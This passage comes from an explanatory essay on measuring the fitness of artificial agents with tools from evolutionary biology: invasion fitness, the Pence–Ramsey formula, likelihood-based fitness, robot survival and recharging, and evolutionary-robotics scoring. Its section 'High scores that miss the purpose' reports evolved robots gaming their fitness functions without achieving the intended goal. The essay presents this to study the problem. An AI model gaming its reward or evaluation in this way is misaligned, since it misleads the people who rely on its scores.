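Invasion fitness can also handle cases where types can't be ranked. *Fitness: static or dynamic?* (Takacs and Bourrat, 2021) describes Gouldian finches, which can have red or black heads. Red-headed birds are more aggressive and do well among black-headed ones, but when they become too common they do worse because they are worse parents. Bargaining agents could behave the same way. Suppose a pushy agent leaves 1.2 copies per month when it is rare among patient ones, and a patient agent leaves 1.1 when it is rare among pushy ones. Each type has positive invasion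 fitness in the other's population, so neither can eliminate the other, and which is fitter depends on which is already common. Metz and colleagues say there is no general sense in which evolution maximises fitness.

The measure assumes that newcomers are too rare to affect conditions, that the established population is large, and that the environment may fluctuate but has no lasting trend. It also assumes that agents have no long-term or preferential dealings with each other, so the formula would fail for copies of a program that recognise and help one another. In the encyclopedia article *Fitness*, Metz (2008) adds that reproduction should be clonal. This is a serious restriction for animals, but it suits software, which people usually copy whole.

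A positive invasion fitness doesn't guarantee success. On the cluster with the launch queue, each of the first newcomer's three copies has a 50% chance of getting a slot. There is a one in eight chance that none of them do, and about a 24% chance that the newcomer's line eventually dies out. Proulx and Day argue that the geometric mean fitness of invaders can give an incomplete picture even in variable environments, where biologists have often used it to find the strategy that nothing can invade.

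The formula can be hard to solve by hand, so Metz and colleagues recommend simulating the population instead. They note that the theory guarantees a single long-run rate to estimate. For a program, this could mean repeatedly releasing a few copies into an established population, much as biologists do with microbes in competition assays.

### Comparing the measures in variable, crowded environments

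Simpler measures would still be useful if they usually gave the same answer as invasion fitness. In *Evolutionary fitness in ecology*, Benton and Grant (2000) examined how often they do by asking how much effort an organism should put into reproduction. They compared environments that differed in how strongly crowding affected the population and how randomly conditions varied. For each environment, they used invasion fitness to find the level of effort that no other level could beat, then compared it with the level that maximised each of several other measures: *r*, a version of *r* for randomly varying conditions (called *a*), lifetime reproductive success ($R_0$), and the arithmetic and geometric means of population size.

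When the population was steady and the environment constant, the measures predicted the same best level of effort. When population size varied, no measure was always right. In most circumstances, population size did best, measures of reproductive performance came next, and measures of population growth did worst.

$R_0$ and *r* agree under constant conditions. They favoured different types in the cluster example, even though the total held steady, because their values came from uncrowded conditions. On the full cluster with the launch queue, A as a newcomer has an $R_0$ of 1.5 and an *r* of 0.14. With random shutdowns, it has an $R_0$ of 0.375 and an *r* of −0.33. A type with an $R_0$ above 1 always has an *r* above zero, so the two measures agree on whether a newcomer can spread if both are measured in the conditions it will face. This is a reason to test artificial agents in a full environment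 rather than an empty one.

Metz and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why population size predicts success better than growth does. If a single food source limits a steady population, and more food always means more offspring over a lifetime, then mutants that can persist on less food can always invade. Types that need less food can often maintain larger populations, and they also make conditions too harsh for their rivals. In the launch queue, A can hold its numbers steady when only a third of new copies get slots, but B needs half. Similarly, a translation agent that can cover its costs at a price too low for its competitors would have an advantage, even if a rival would have grown faster when prices were high.

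Benton and Grant compared the measures for one kind of decision, so their ranking may not apply to every trait of an AI system. But their comparison shows that a high growth rate can be a poor guide in a variable, crowded environment. This is a problem for the best-known general definition of fitness, which is a growth rate.

### The Pence–Ramsey formula

Pence and Ramsey wanted a definition of fitness that would avoid the known problems with counting expected offspring. The count leaves out variation and timing, and it misses faults that appear only in later generations. For example, some fruit flies carry a "grandchildless" mutation that doesn't change how many offspring they have but makes all of those offspring sterile. A program could similarly make many working copies of itself that lack the file they need to copy themselves.

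Their solution is to consider every population that could descend from an individual. Let *n*(*t*) be the number of descendants at time *t*, which depends on which of these populations comes about, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. The individual's fitness, *F*, is then given by

$$\ln F = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ln n(t)]}{t}$$

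To calculate *F*, we take the logarithm of each population's size at time *t*, average the logarithms weighted by probability, and divide by *t*. We then take the limit as *t* goes to infinity and exponentiate it. *F* is the factor by which the individual's descendants multiply per unit of time in the long run.

For the earlier examples, the formula gives 1.44 per month for type A and 2 for type B, so B is fitter. It gives 2 per generation for Brandon's steady type and 1.73 for the alternating one, the same as their geometric means. A grandchildless fly can't have a high value, because its descendants die out after one generation. Pence and Ramsey also show that the formula reduces to the usual short-term measures under simplifying assumptions. If nothing carries over between generations and variation is negligible, *F* over one generation is the expected number of offspring, and dividing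 its logarithm by the generation length gives *r*.

Pence and Ramsey use an infinite time span because they think any cutoff would be arbitrary. One earlier definition used the probability that descendants would survive for a hundred million years. There is no clear reason to count a birth one year before that deadline but not one a year after it.

The formula applies only when selection doesn't depend on crowding and population size isn't chaotic. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that selection must be density dependent, which is the opposite of what the paper says.) Pence and Ramsey say that adaptive dynamics, the branch of mathematical biology built on invasion fitness, has more complex models without these limits. The logarithm of their formula, ln *F*, is the same quantity as the measure *a* in Benton and Grant's comparison, which was in the group that did worst when population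 size varied. However, Pence and Ramsey don't claim that their formula works under crowding.

Extinction causes another problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if an individual has any chance of leaving no descendants, the average is minus infinity and *F* is zero. Nearly every robot could break before anyone copies it, so nearly all would have zero fitness. Pence and Ramsey acknowledge that assuming a population can't go extinct is unrealistic. They suggest treating extinction as a fall below some small number, or adding random variation to the environment. It is easier to apply the formula to a large group of agents of the same type, for which sudden extinction is unlikely over the period studied.

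### Whether anyone can forecast long-term fitness

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020) argue in *Taming fitness* that no single number can explain and predict evolutionary success in general. They start with environments that change permanently, which they illustrate with a game.

The game uses two coins. Suppose the red one lands heads 90% of the time and the blue one lands tails 90% of the time. A player who has bet on heads scores a point for each head. If someone rolls a die before every toss to choose the coin, the player will average half a point per toss in the long run. This is also true if the coin changes only when the die shows a six, because both coins will still get equal use eventually. But if someone rolls the die once and uses the same coin for every toss, the player's long-run average will be either 0.9 or 0.1, even though the expected score per toss is still 0.5.

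Doulcier and colleagues compare the players to dark and pale moths, and the coins to dark and pale forests. A moth's average success over both kinds of forest is a reasonable forecast of its future success if a factory might open or close at any time. But if the factory will darken the trees permanently, the average is a poor forecast because it includes success in pale forests, which the moths will never live in again.

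A longer time span would allow even rare changes to reverse, but over a long enough span, mutations will turn some descendants of dark moths pale and some descendants of pale moths dark. Both types then have mixed descendants, so their average growth rates converge.

Organisms also change their own environments, which makes their fitness harder to compare. Weeds that colonise cleared land help form the soil in which forest ferns later grow. Cyanobacteria put oxygen into the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. To compare the fitness of cyanobacteria and mammals in every environment either could face, we would need a time span long enough for the atmosphere to change back. Doulcier and colleagues argue that by then it would make no difference which of the two we had started with, and all organisms would have the same fitness.

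The Pence–Ramsey formula is a good test of this argument because it is the most careful attempt at a long-term measure. Suppose a government will decide once and for all whether software agents may make payments. If it says yes, type P will double every year and type Q will stay level. If it says no, Q will double every year and P will stay level. The two decisions are equally likely. The formula gives both types a fitness of about 1.41, but neither will ever grow at that rate. The formula's conditions exclude permanent one-off changes like this, so the example limits where the formula applies rather than refuting it. Pence and Ramsey could also fairly reply that *F* is a disposition, and that P and Q are equally well placed before the decision. But a company that wants to know which type to expect in ten years will learn more from a separate forecast for each decision.

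Mutation is a bigger problem because it arises even in a constant environment. Suppose a fast type doubles in each generation and a slow type multiplies by 1.5, but 1% of the copies of each are the other type. Pence and Ramsey count every descendant fully, however different it is from its ancestor. In a large population, their formula therefore gives both types a fitness of about 1.98, because even a group of slow founders will eventually have mostly fast descendants. Yet in the long run, the fast founders have about 33 times as many descendants as an equal number of slow ones. The formula doesn't reflect this permanent lead because it divides by a time that grows without limit.

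Pence and Ramsey anticipate the related objection that selection acts in the present and can't respond to the distant future. They reply that physicists describe uranium by its half-life, which refers to what will happen over thousands of years, even though radioactive decay also acts only in the present. The comparison shows that a definition can refer to the future. But a decaying atom doesn't usually change the half-lives of the atoms around it, whereas organisms often change the conditions their descendants and rivals will face.

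Doulcier and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against using *F* as a forecast, but weaker against using it as a definition for populations that live in steady, uncrowded environments and whose types rarely turn into each other. Artificial agents could easily fall outside those limits. For example, a popular coding agent might fill public websites with code that developers later use to train its successors. A lineage of AI systems that design their successors would change its types and its environment together, so it would need its own growth exponent.

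Doulcier and colleagues recommend measuring fitness over a period short enough to ignore mutation, and only across environments that can change back into one another. Researchers can calculate invasion fitness under those conditions, see which type takes over, and then calculate it again for the new environment. Takacs and Bourrat similarly note that biologists often want to know what will happen over roughly 1 to 100 generations, and an average over infinitely many generations may not help with that. Doulcier and colleagues suggest going back to more detailed records, such as birth and death rates, if their assumptions fail too.

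### Fitness as a likelihood function

All the measures so far start with numbers of copies. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) starts with the environment instead. It treats each type as a prediction about which conditions will occur, and defines the type's fitness by how well that prediction matches what happens.

The idea relies on a similarity between natural selection and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. In Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis gains credibility if it gave a high probability to what we then observed. This probability is called the hypothesis's likelihood. In selection, a type gains a larger share of the population if its relative fitness is high. The two calculations have the same form, so Bettencourt and colleagues write the fitness of type *s* in environmental state *e* as

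$$w_s(e) = \alpha(e)\,p(e\mid s)$$

where *p*(*e* | *s*) is the probability that type *s* in effect gives to state *e*, and α(*e*) is a scaling factor that is the same for every type.

Suppose a translation company gets mostly French work on some days and mostly German work on others. A French specialist leaves two copies on a French day and half a copy on a German day, and a German specialist does the reverse. With α = 2.5, the French specialist in effect bets 80% on French days and 20% on German days. If each type starts as half the population, one French day raises the French specialists' share to 80%. Someone who started with equal confidence in two hypotheses, one giving French days a probability of 80% and the other 20%, would also have 80% confidence in the first after one French day.

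Over many days, the average growth rate of a type is

$$\bar{\gamma}_s = \ln\alpha - H(E) - D\bigl(p(E)\,\|\,p(E\mid s)\bigr)$$

where *H*(*E*) measures how unpredictable the environment is and *D* measures how far the type's implied probabilities are from the true ones. Only *D* differs between types, so the type with the most accurate probabilities grows fastest. If 70% of days are French, the French specialist grows at about 0.28 per day. A generalist that in effect bets 70% on French days leaves 1.75 copies on those days and 0.75 on German days, and it grows at about 0.31. It beats the specialist because it loses less on German days, for the same reason that the geometric mean penalises variation.

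Bettencourt and colleagues also conclude that the share of a population doing each task will come to match the share of days that favour it. Their derivation assumes that every agent does the matching task in each state, so it applies to agents that can switch. If the only types were fixed French and German specialists, selection alone would make nearly the whole population French specialists.

The paper claims that this definition solves the tautology problem because it describes how a type relates to its environment rather than how many offspring it happened to leave. The definition can solve the problem if someone works out *p*(*e* | *s*) from the type's traits, for example by testing how well the agent translates each language before it goes on sale. But in the paper's own example of choosing between tasks, the probabilities come from rescaling the payoffs that determine how many copies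 each type leaves. Someone who takes those payoffs from past copying is still measuring reproduction.

Some advantages also have nothing to do with prediction. Suppose two agents translate equally well, but one is cheaper to run and leaves three copies on every kind of day while the other leaves two. Each agent's probabilities must add up to 100% over the possible kinds of day, so the cheaper agent can't assign a higher probability than the other to every kind. The definition can represent its advantage only by adding something artificial, such as a kind of day that never occurs but to which the more expensive agent assigns some of its probability.

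The mathematics is exact for asexual types that copy in discrete steps with no mutation or drift, which is close to how a company copies software. It is most useful when agents differ in how they handle a known mix of conditions. When they differ in price or speed, counting copies is simpler.

### Matching the measure to the situation

The table is for investigators who have already chosen a unit and an environment. If a situation fits more than one row, invasion fitness is usually the safest choice, provided its assumptions hold.

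| Situation | Measure |
|---|---|
| Predicting how many agents of one type will be running next month | Absolute fitness, *w* |
| Comparing types that copy in step in the same conditions | Relative fitness, *w* ÷ average *w* |
| There is room to grow, conditions are steady, and types copy at different ages | Growth rate, *r* |
| The environment is full, and crowding reduces every type's lifetime copies by the same proportion | Lifetime copies, $R_0$ |
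| The environment is full, and crowding reduces every agent's survival in each time step by the same proportion | Growth rate, *r* |
| There is room to grow, but good and bad periods affect all agents of a type at once | Geometric mean fitness |
| A new type enters an established population, or success depends on which types are common | Invasion fitness |
| Faults may appear only after several generations, in a steady and uncrowded environment | Pence–Ramsey formula, estimated over many generations |
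| Types differ in how they handle a known mix of conditions, and tests can show how well each handles them | Likelihood |
| A permanent change may happen, such as a new law | A separate estimate for each possible outcome |

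## Measuring survival, energy use and useful work

NASA's Viking lander went to Mars with its own nuclear power source and made no copies of itself. A measure based on copying would give it the same score as a lander that crashed on arrival. When agents rarely or never copy themselves, an investigator can assess their ecological fitness by measuring how long they last, how they get and use energy, and how much useful work they do.

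### Competing, cooperating and constructing

Peacock (2011), in *The three faces of ecological fitness*, defines fitness as the properties of organisms that explain their survival in the broadest sense. Like Bouchard, he treats reproduction as only one way to persist. He argues that growth in numbers matters mainly while a new species is establishing itself, which may be a short part of its history. That early growth may not explain why some species then persist for millions of years.

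Peacock divides ecological fitness into three abilities, using the image of a pie. An organism can compete for a bigger slice, cooperate by sharing the pie in a way that also benefits its partners, or construct a bigger pie. The third idea comes from Alfred Lotka, who wrote in 1922 about how species capture energy. If organisms already use all the available energy, a species can gain only by diverting some from the others, but a species that can capture unused energy will increase the total flow through the living system. Lotka thought natural selection would preserve such species and increase their numbers. Plants, for example, capture more energy than they need and so feed other organisms. Animals can increase the flow indirectly, as people do when they cultivate soil so that more plants grow.

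If five weeding robots share solar panels that supply 1,000 watt-hours a day, an equal share is 200 each. A robot that always reaches the socket first and takes 300 is good at competing. This ability is the easiest to measure, since it requires only a meter on the socket, but the reading depends on the rivals. If the other four robots were equally quick, the same robot would get only 200.

Cooperation is harder to measure because it belongs to a partnership rather than to a single agent. If two robots each pull 1,000 weeds a day alone but pull a total of 2,600 as a pair, there is no obvious way to divide the extra 600 between them. Peacock notes that natural selection often acts on a partnership as a whole. He also says that understanding when organisms switch from competing to cooperating is a central unsolved problem, so a pair that cooperates well in one test might not in another.

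To measure construction, an investigator has to know what would have happened without the constructor. Peacock illustrates this with an imaginary organism he calls an "anti-parasite". It is always extremely rare and has little direct contact with other species, but like a gardener it keeps its surroundings able to support life. Peacock would count it among the fittest of organisms, yet neither a census nor a record of its energy use would show this. The best test is to remove the constructor and watch what happens to everything else. This is seldom practical in a forest but easier with robots, since an owner of five can switch one off for a month.

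The robot example also shows a weakness in Lotka's argument. Suppose one robot spends 50 watt-hours a day wiping dust off the panels, which raises the daily supply from 1,000 to 1,150. If the robots share this equally, each gets 230. The cleaner has 180 left after cleaning, less than the 200 it would have had if nobody cleaned, while the other four are better off. Selection will favour constructors only if they keep enough of the extra energy, or if the whole system would fail without them. Peacock's anti-parasite is closer to the second case. Its work may explain why the ecosystem lasts, but not why the anti-parasite does better than a neighbour that benefits from that work without doing it.

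The total flow of energy is also a poor measure of construction when agents can waste energy. A robot that left a heater running all night would increase the flow without helping anything survive. For machines, a more informative measure is the energy an agent makes available to others minus the energy it uses.

### Staying within limits

In his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as its body temperature. A robot's essential variables might be its battery charge and the temperature of its motors. An agent is viable as long as all its essential variables stay within their limits.

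Some researchers build agents around this idea. Strannegård, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution and Learning in Artificial Ecosystems*, trace it to Wilson, who in 1986 defined an "animat" as an artificial animal whose only goal is homeostasis, or keeping its internal conditions steady. In their model, each need, such as water or energy, has a level between 0 and 1 that changes over time. An animat learns separately how good each action is for each need, so it can learn that drinking helps with thirst but not with hunger. We can also measure the viability of agents that don't pursue it, just as we can check whether a toaster stays below its maximum safe temperature even though it has no goals.

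The simplest measure of viability is time to failure, *T*, how long an agent runs before it crosses a limit. Another is the probability of surviving a set period, $S(t) = P(T > t)$. Average time to failure and survival probability can rank two agents differently. Suppose robot A has a 1% chance of failing each day and robot B runs for 60 days until a part wears out. A lasts longer on average, about 100 days to B's 60. But B is certain to complete a 50-day job, while A has only a 61% chance. A is the better choice for a 90-day job, because it has a 40% chance of finishing and B has none.

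Average time to failure is also easy to get wrong if a test ends while some agents are still running. Say someone tests ten robots for 30 days, and four fail after 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. The average for those four is 12.5 days, which ignores the six still running on day 30. If the risk of failure is constant, a better estimate is the total running time of all ten robots divided by the number of failures, or 230 ÷ 4 = 57.5 days.

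An investigator who can't wait for failures can measure the margin, which is the distance from the nearest limit. If variable *i* has the value $x_i$ and must stay between $L_i$ and $U_i$, the margin is

$$m = \min_i \frac{\min(x_i - L_i,\; U_i - x_i)}{U_i - L_i}$$

For a variable with only one dangerous limit, such as battery charge, we use only the distance from that limit. A robot with 30% of its charge left has a battery margin of 0.3. If its motor is at 70°C and works between −10°C and 90°C, the temperature margin is 0.2. The robot's overall margin is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

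A margin doesn't show how quickly the agent is approaching the limit. Dividing the distance to each limit by the current rate of change gives the time left, which is often more useful. A motor at 70°C that is heating by 5°C a minute will reach its 90°C limit in four minutes, while the battery might last another two hours. Neither calculation covers a danger missing from the list of variables, such as a ditch in the robot's path.

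### A cycle of work and refuelling

A robot that never left its charger could have an excellent margin while doing no work. A useful robot that supplies its own energy must repeatedly work, find fuel and refuel. McFarland and Spier (1997) called this a basic cycle in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, report that McFarland and Spier showed that a robot can manage two resources with a simple rule based on its deficit in each resource and on cues from its surroundings.

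Wawerla and Vaughan object that a robot following this rule reacts only to present conditions, without planning ahead or allowing for the energy used in switching tasks. It might set off for the charger, detect some work nearby and turn back, wasting energy each time it switches.

Their own model has a charger and a work site some distance apart. The robot earns a reward for each moment of work, and the same work is worth less the later it happens. If the trip back takes time $\tau_d$ and uses energy at the rate $\dot{e}_d$, the robot should normally stop working when its remaining energy falls to

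$$\epsilon = \tau_d\,\dot{e}_d$$

This is just enough to reach the charger. If the robot stopped earlier, it would postpone work that is worth more now. If it stopped later, it would run out of energy on the way and never work again.

The table applies this rule to a weeding robot with a 600 watt-hour battery. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Time (hours) | Change in energy (watt-hours) |
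|---|---:|---:|
| Drive to the field | 0.2 | −20 |
| Pull weeds | 4.0 | −560 |
| Drive back to the charger | 0.2 | −20 |
| Recharge | 2.0 | +600 |
| Whole cycle | 6.4 | 0 |

If the robot pulls 300 weeds per hour of weeding, it pulls 1,200 per cycle, or about 188 per hour of the whole cycle and 2 per watt-hour. A second robot that pulls 350 weeds per hour of weeding looks better in a short demonstration. But if it uses 250 watts while weeding, compared with the first robot's 140, it has to leave the field after 2.24 hours, and it averages about 169 weeds per hour of its cycle and 1.3 per watt-hour. A fair comparison of two robots' work should therefore cover at least one full cycle.

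The stopping rule includes no spare energy for a trip that takes longer than expected. In the simulation that Wawerla and Vaughan used to test their model, the trip took about 85 seconds but could vary by up to 6 seconds. They suggest using average rates in a real robot, but a robot that kept just enough energy for an average trip could run out on about half its journeys. A reserve need not reduce output much. If the weeding robot stops with 40 watt-hours left instead of 20, it can survive a return trip that takes twice as long as usual, and its output falls by only about 0.3%.

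There is an exception to the rule. Let β be the factor by which the value of work shrinks in each unit of time, $R_0$ the value of the first working period and *T* the length of a cycle. A robot that repeats the cycle forever earns

$$R_0(1 + \beta^{T} + \beta^{2T} + \cdots) = \frac{R_0}{1-\beta^{T}}$$

If the robot keeps working until its battery is empty, it earns $R_0$ plus a bonus, $R_+$, for the extra work it does with the energy it would have spent on the trip back. This is the better choice when $R_0 + R_+$ is more than the total it would earn by returning. In the weeding example, the bonus is less than nine extra minutes of weeding, so it is worth more than all future cycles only if the value of the work falls by more than about 58% an hour. Weeding is not that urgent, but a search for trapped miners might be.

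Urgency also affects how long the robot should charge. Wawerla and Vaughan note that roboticists generally assume a robot should recharge fully at each opportunity, but this isn't always best. For a single job starting with an empty battery, their best charging time is

$$\hat{\tau}_r = \frac{\log_\beta\!\left(\frac{1}{k_1+1}\right) + 2\tau_d k_2}{k_1}$$

where $k_1$ is the rate of charging divided by the rate at which work uses energy, and $k_2$ is the rate at which travel uses energy divided by that same working rate. If the value of weeding halved every hour, the weeding robot should leave the charger after about 54 minutes, with its battery less than half full. There seems to be no such formula for repeated jobs, but a robot can compare the possible charging times one by one. The robot in their simulation would have fewer than 3,000 to check.

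In the model, the robot's survival is valuable only because a working robot earns more. Wawerla and Vaughan say the owner is indifferent to how long the robot lasts, which they see as a key difference between robots and animals. An investigator who reports only total work would therefore give the highest score in an emergency to a robot that abandons its own survival, while one who reports only time to failure would prefer the robot that stays on its charger.

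### The Brussels robot ecosystem

In that model, working only uses up energy. Luc Steels and David McFarland had the basic idea for an ecosystem in which work also provides energy, and the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built it. According to Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem*, it contained small mobile robots made from toy construction kits, a charging station with a bright light on top, and boxes with lamps inside. The researchers called the boxes "competitors" because their lamps drew on the same energy supply as the charging station. The robots' work was to dim the lamps by knocking against the boxes, and they received energy for doing it.

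One part of the robots' software steered them towards the lamps, and another made them back away from anything they touched. As a result, a robot would drive at a box, bump into it, back off and drive at it again until the lamp dimmed and stopped attracting it. The robots hit stronger competitors more times, although nobody had programmed them to fight the boxes or specified how many times to hit them.

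A robot's energy level gives some indication of its usefulness in this ecosystem, because the work people want done also keeps the charging station supplied. Money could link work and survival in the same way for software agents, for example in simulated businesses run by language models.

The link between energy and useful work can fail when agents share the energy they free. Suppose that dimming a lamp uses 8 units of a robot's energy and frees 20 units, which four robots share equally at the charger. If all four dim a lamp each, every robot receives 20 units and uses 8, for a net gain of 12. If one stays by the charger while the other three work, it receives 15 units and uses none, while the workers net only 7 each. The idle robot gains the most energy despite doing the least work. Constructor University lists this problem among the ecosystem's research topics as the N-player prisoners'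 dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. To detect idle robots, an investigator would have to count each robot's knocks as well as read its battery.

A later version added a "head", a camera on a movable mount. It couldn't travel to the charging station, so it had to cooperate with the mobile robots to get energy. Without them it would soon fail, so any measure of its viability would also depend on them.

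### Explicit and implicit fitness functions

The Brussels robots got energy for their work without anyone scoring them. Engineers who evolve robot controllers, however, usually score them with a fitness function. Floreano and Urzelai classify these functions along three axes in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*.

| Question | One end of the axis | The other end |
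|---|---|---|
| Does the score depend on causes or effects? | Functional: it measures how the controller works, such as the rhythm at which it moves the legs | Behavioural: it measures the result, such as the distance the robot covers |
| Who can measure it? | External: it needs outside equipment, such as a camera that tracks the robot | Internal: the robot's own sensors are enough, as with its battery level |
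| How much does the designer specify? | Explicit: it has many components, such as food gathered, distance from predators and recognition of its own kind | Implicit: it has few or none, as when agents reproduce once they have enough energy |

Each choice has drawbacks. A functional score can produce exactly the movement the designer had in mind, but it won't detect a worn wheel that makes the robot veer to one side. A behavioural score would reflect the wheel's effect on distance, but it may also reward a robot that crawls when the designer wanted it to walk. External scores can be precise, but the equipment they need may not be available outside the laboratory. Explicit scores give the designer more control, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each component. Floreano and Urzelai prefer behavioural, internal and implicit functions for robots that must adapt to unpredictable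 surroundings.

In one of their experiments, a small robot called a Khepera could switch on a light by driving over a black patch at one end of a rectangular arena. It earned a point for every tenth of a second it spent on a grey patch at the other end while the light was on. Its score was the number of points divided by 500, the number of tenths of a second in a trial. The score didn't reward avoiding walls, finding the switch or heading towards the light, so evolution alone determined the route. A robot that switched on the light but never reached the grey patch scored zero, as did one that never moved.

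If every robot in the first generation scores zero on a fitness function, selection has no basis for choosing among them. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) call this the bootstrap problem in their survey, *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*. They sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about the solution. At one extreme, the designer supplies examples of the correct response to each situation. At the other, an "aggregate" function measures only success or failure, such as how many objects a robot has brought back to its nest by the end of a trial. The classes in between include functions that reward simple skills first, training in gradually harder environments, and competition between robots.

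Nelson and colleagues call a fitness function "behavioural" if it rewards how a robot acts, not what it achieves. Floreano and Urzelai use the word differently, so the distance a robot covers could be behavioural in their paper and aggregate in Nelson's. Nelson and colleagues suggest rewarding some partial progress at first. Once a few robots can manage the task, they suggest scoring only success or failure and having robots compete so that the task keeps getting harder. Their survey can't show how often any approach works, because researchers are less likely to publish attempts that produced no working controller.

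### High scores that miss the purpose

Suppose an engineer wants robots to avoid obstacles and gives them points for turning when their front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that the robots then learn to turn when their sensors fire, which isn't the same as avoiding objects. A robot could get points by spinning beside a wall, and it might still hit a table whose edge is above its sensors.

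Floreano and Urzelai describe an imaginary fitness function for legged robots, $f_2 = c + d$. The first part, *c*, rises with the electric current that the robot sends to its motors. The second, *d*, is highest when a sensor under its belly isn't touching the floor. A robot that walks briskly with its body raised will score well, but so will one that dances on the spot. They compare this with

$$f_1 = 2a + bd$$

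where *a* rewards a particular rhythm of leg movement and *b* is the distance covered. Dancing would no longer earn anything from the second term, because *b* would stay near zero. But $f_1$ is more explicit, requires equipment to measure distance, and may take more generations to produce a good walker.

Real robots have also evolved shortcuts. Floreano and Urzelai mention a robot that evolved to tell shapes apart in an experiment by Harvey and his colleagues. It compared the activity of two well-placed light receptors instead of analysing the image. This solved the test efficiently, but the high score could be misleading if the experimenters wanted a robot that could recognise the same shapes in a different room, because controllers that exploit regularities in one environment often fail when conditions change.

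A score can also misdirect selection. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) gives the example of a robot in a maze that scores higher the closer it gets to the goal. If a wall blocks the direct route, the best-scoring robots may all end up pressed against it, while those that start on the longer route score poorly and leave no copies. One solution is to reward robots for finishing in places that earlier robots haven't reached. Designers of rewards for learning agents face similar problems, since they too must choose something measurable to stand for what they want.

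An investigator can check for this kind of failure by measuring the intended result separately from the score. For the legged robots, a tape measure would be enough. The separate measure should not influence which robots are copied, because if it did, selection would also favour robots that exploit its weaknesses.

### Selecting separately for survival and work

To combine survival and work in a single score, a designer must decide how much weight to give each. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) presents a method called MONEE that is intended to avoid this choice. The environment determines which controllers survive, and task performance determines which of the survivors become parents.

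They simulated 100 small wheeled robots, called e-pucks, in an arena with obstacles and 300 pucks, half green and half red. A robot collected a puck by driving over it, and a new one then appeared elsewhere. Each robot carried a genome, a list of 54 numbers that determined how its sensors controlled its wheels. Each robot was active for about 2,000 time steps and then sat still as an "egg" for 200. Active robots that came within about nine body lengths of an egg sent it their genome and puck count. After the 200 steps, the egg chose one of the genomes it had received, favouring those with higher counts, and started a new life with a slightly mutated copy.

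No robot could die early in this simulation, so time to failure would have been the same for all of them. Only genomes could fail to survive, either because their robots reached no eggs or because no egg selected them. Haasdijk and colleagues therefore measured viability as the number of genomes that eggs received. They ran the simulation 64 times for a million time steps each and compared it with a version in which eggs selected genomes at random.

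The robots in the random version picked up pucks only by accident. With MONEE, the number of pucks collected rose quickly after about 100,000 steps, reached a far higher level and was still increasing at the end. The extra collecting did not reduce viability, since eggs in both versions ended up receiving about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps. Robots first evolved to travel further, which brought them to more eggs, and the number of pucks they collected then had more influence on which robots had offspring.

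To measure selection pressure, Haasdijk and colleagues tested whether robots with offspring were more likely than others to have travelled farther or collected more pucks than average. They treated a lower *p*-value as a sign of stronger pressure. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one by chance if there were none. But *p*-values also fall when there are more robots to compare. Halving the robots' lifetimes increased the apparent pressure to collect pucks by orders of magnitude, and part of that increase may have come from counting nearly twice as many completed lives in each period.

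MONEE also includes a "market" to stop the whole population from concentrating on one task. Each egg gives more weight to the puck colour that is scarcer in the counts it has received. If the genomes reaching an egg have collected 30 green pucks and 10 red ones in total, a red puck is worth three green ones. A robot with four pucks of each colour then scores the equivalent of 16 green pucks and beats a robot with 12 green pucks.

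When robots could collect pucks of both colours freely, the market made no significant difference. Haasdijk and colleagues then made robots slower if they mixed colours, so that a robot with equal numbers of red and green pucks moved at half speed. Without the market, most populations collected almost nothing but one colour, whereas with it they collected roughly equal amounts of both, mostly because individual robots continued to collect both. The market failed when the penalty for mixing was so high that every robot had to specialise. It was more effective at countering unequal rewards. Even when a green puck earned 100 times as many points as a red one, the robots put considerable effort into collecting red pucks.

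These experiments don't show that MONEE can protect survival when work is dangerous. Driving around the arena helped robots both find pucks and meet eggs, so the two demands rarely conflicted. Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in which the two demands do conflict.

In such a test, a genome could make up for poor survival by doing better at the next stage, as the showy peacock does. Suppose a cautious genome reaches ten eggs and has a 10% chance that each will choose it, while a bold one neglects the eggs to collect more pucks, so it reaches only four but has a 30% chance with each. The bold genome will spread because it leaves 1.2 copies on average, compared with 1 for the cautious genome. A designer who wants to prevent this could set a minimum standard of survival and compare the work of only those agents that meet it.

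## Telling adaptation from luck

The bold robot genome in the last example leaves 1.2 copies on average, and the cautious one leaves 1. If someone released one robot with each genome, and the eggs chose independently, the cautious genome would leave more copies about 28% of the time, so anyone who watched a single trial could easily pick the wrong genome as the fitter one. This mistake is easier to avoid with artificial agents than with wild animals, because an experimenter can repeat the trial, grow one agent alone, or build a comparison population in which success depends only on chance.

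### Growing one digital organism alone

Avida is a computer platform for evolving digital organisms. Each organism is a list of instructions that reproduces by copying itself line by line into another part of the computer's memory. At each line, there is a small chance, set by the experimenter, that a random instruction ends up in the copy instead of the right one (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014, *Is information a selectable trait?*).

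An organism multiplies faster if it needs fewer steps to copy itself or if it gets more processor time. It can earn extra time by doing calculations on numbers that the environment supplies. Mirmomeni and colleagues rewarded nine logical operations, such as AND and OR. The ancestor they started with had 100 instructions and could copy itself but couldn't perform any of these operations.

In these experiments, organisms that copy themselves faster tend to take over, but Avida doesn't calculate their fitness. Researchers estimate an organism's fitness separately, by letting it grow alone in a virtual dish. They divide the energy it gets for executing its instructions by the number of instructions it needs to produce one offspring. The ancestor's fitness is 0.2494, the value that 97 units of energy and 389 instructions would give. An organism with twice the fitness should produce offspring twice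 as fast, and one that can't copy itself has a fitness of zero.

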